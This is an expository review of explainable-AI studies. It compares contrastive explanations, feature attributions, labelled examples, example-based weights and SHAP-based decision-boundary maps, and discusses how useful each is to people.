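Luss, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*, asked which explanations people found useful. A classifier labelled photographs of celebrities by age, sex and whether they were smiling. The contrastive explanation included an altered photograph with a different label and a list of the additions that changed the label, such as makeup or a fringe. It also included a small part of the original photograph that was enough to produce the original label.

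Two hundred people rated this contrastive explanation slightly more useful than LIME and Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map from a network's gradients. When the researchers separated the explanation's two parts for half of the participants, the altered photograph accounted for the advantage, and the part of the original photograph did about as well as Grad-CAM.

The altered photographs came with words that named the differences, whereas participants had to interpret the heat maps themselves. The advantage may therefore come from the words rather than the contrast between photographs. Participants also never predicted a label, so their ratings don't show whether they understood the classifier better.

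Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate the explanations, and found no evidence that the ratings predicted how much an explanation helped participants predict the classifier's output on edited inputs. The composite explanation received some of the highest ratings but didn't clearly improve accuracy. A company that chooses explanations by how much its customers like them could easily pick one that teaches customers little about the classifier.

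### Which questions suit which explanation

An attribution usually works better when someone asks how much a feature matters. A rejected applicant might want to know whether to focus on savings or employment, and a gradient of (1,2) gives their relative effects directly.

Attributions can also reveal unintended shortcuts. Ross and colleagues put grey patches in the corners of handwritten digits. During training, the shade of the patch depended on the digit, but in the test images it was random. The network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images, and both LIME and gradients highlighted the patches. A few labelled digits might make someone suspect the patches, but confirming the suspicion would take a pair of images that differed only in the patch's shade.

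In the Bayesian Teaching experiments, saliency maps also helped people predict an image classifier's mistakes more than examples did, although those examples didn't have the classifier's own labels.

Labelled examples are better than feature attributions for questions about the label itself, such as whether another thousand in savings would be enough for a loan. An applicant can answer this from an attribution only if they also know the cut-off and do the sum. Examples are also useful when the important property has no location in an image, such as its colour or the overall shape of an object.

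The reader's background also matters. Hase and Bansal recruited students with some training because the explanations involved probabilities and other quantitative ideas, so their result for LIME may not hold for someone who has never seen a linear model. Sixt and colleagues taught participants the task with three short videos, and most of them could then use the grid of images.

A lender that wants to keep its formula private has a reason to prefer labelled examples, because customers can copy a model with far fewer queries if they get gradients instead of labels.

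### Combining the two

The lending model shows why combining labelled examples with the gradient might work. Locating its straight boundary takes about two bracketing pairs, or one pair and the gradient. The pair (4,4) and (4,5) places the cut-off between 12 and 14, and the gradient shows how the boundary continues from there. With a hundred features, the gradient would replace about 99 pairs. If the boundary is curved, the gradient and the pair describe only the nearby part of it.

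Of these experiments, Hase and Bansal's composite came closest to testing weights and examples together. It showed participants LIME's weights and the last step across the boundary, but also an Anchor rule and a prototype. Its disappointing results may be due to the amount of material rather than to combining weights and examples. A fairer test would give people a single bracketing pair and one set of weights.

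Attributions can also help choose the examples. The analogy method of Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues can favour pairs whose similarity looks the same according to the attribution, so that both explanations agree. The researchers switched this option off in their experiments to test the analogies on their own. Some participants said they wanted to see both kinds of explanation so they could use one to check the other.

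#### Scoring examples instead of features

An example attribution gives a weight to each training case instead of each feature. The weights are chosen so that the weighted sum of the cases' labels equals the prediction. Suppose approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0. If five past applicants each have a weight of 0.2 and four of them were approved, the prediction is 0.8.

In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) get these weights by using a network's internal features to classify each case by its nearest neighbours. They report that a few training cases can account for a prediction without any loss of accuracy compared with the original network, although accuracy can depend heavily on which layer the features come from.

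The weights explain the nearest-neighbour classifier, not the network. The two could be equally accurate and still label some cases differently, so an explainer should check that they agree on the case in question. The weights also show which past cases mattered but not which of their features did.

#### Maps of the boundary based on SHAP values

Watkin and colleagues use attributions to map a classifier's whole decision boundary. Their method, ShapDBM, calculates SHAP values for every image in a dataset and places images with similar values close together on a flat map. A neural network then learns to turn any point on the map into an image. The classifier labels these images, and each label determines the colour of its point. The boundaries are the lines where the colours meet.

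Ordinary boundary maps place images together if their pixels are similar. On SVHN, a collection of photographed digits, this broke the map into tiny fragments, and only 25% of the images landed in an area with the colour of their predicted label. ShapDBM, which uses SHAP values instead of pixels, raised this to 85%. It did slightly worse than the ordinary maps on the simpler MNIST digits (92% compared with about 96%) and on photographs of aeroplanes, cats, deer and ships (44% compared with 49%).

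Some digits appeared in more than one area of the SVHN map. When the researchers looked at images from these areas, they found that the network treated light digits on dark backgrounds differently from dark digits on light ones. The attributions had grouped the images, but the researchers needed the examples to see what the images in each group had in common.

They then trained a network on data in which they had reduced the 3s and 7s to outlines, and accuracy rose by 1.3 percentage points. This gain is hard to interpret because, in actual use, the 3s and 7s can't be picked out for outlining until the images have been classified. If the researchers also used the true labels to choose which test images to outline, an outline would have marked an image as a 3 or a 7.

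The map took about 21 hours to compute for SVHN, though a sample of 10,000 images produced one of similar quality in about three hours. The images it generates can also look quite unlike real ones, and those of aeroplanes and animals didn't resemble the originals at all. Anyone who wants to show examples from either side of a line on the map should therefore look for real images nearby and check how the target model labels them.
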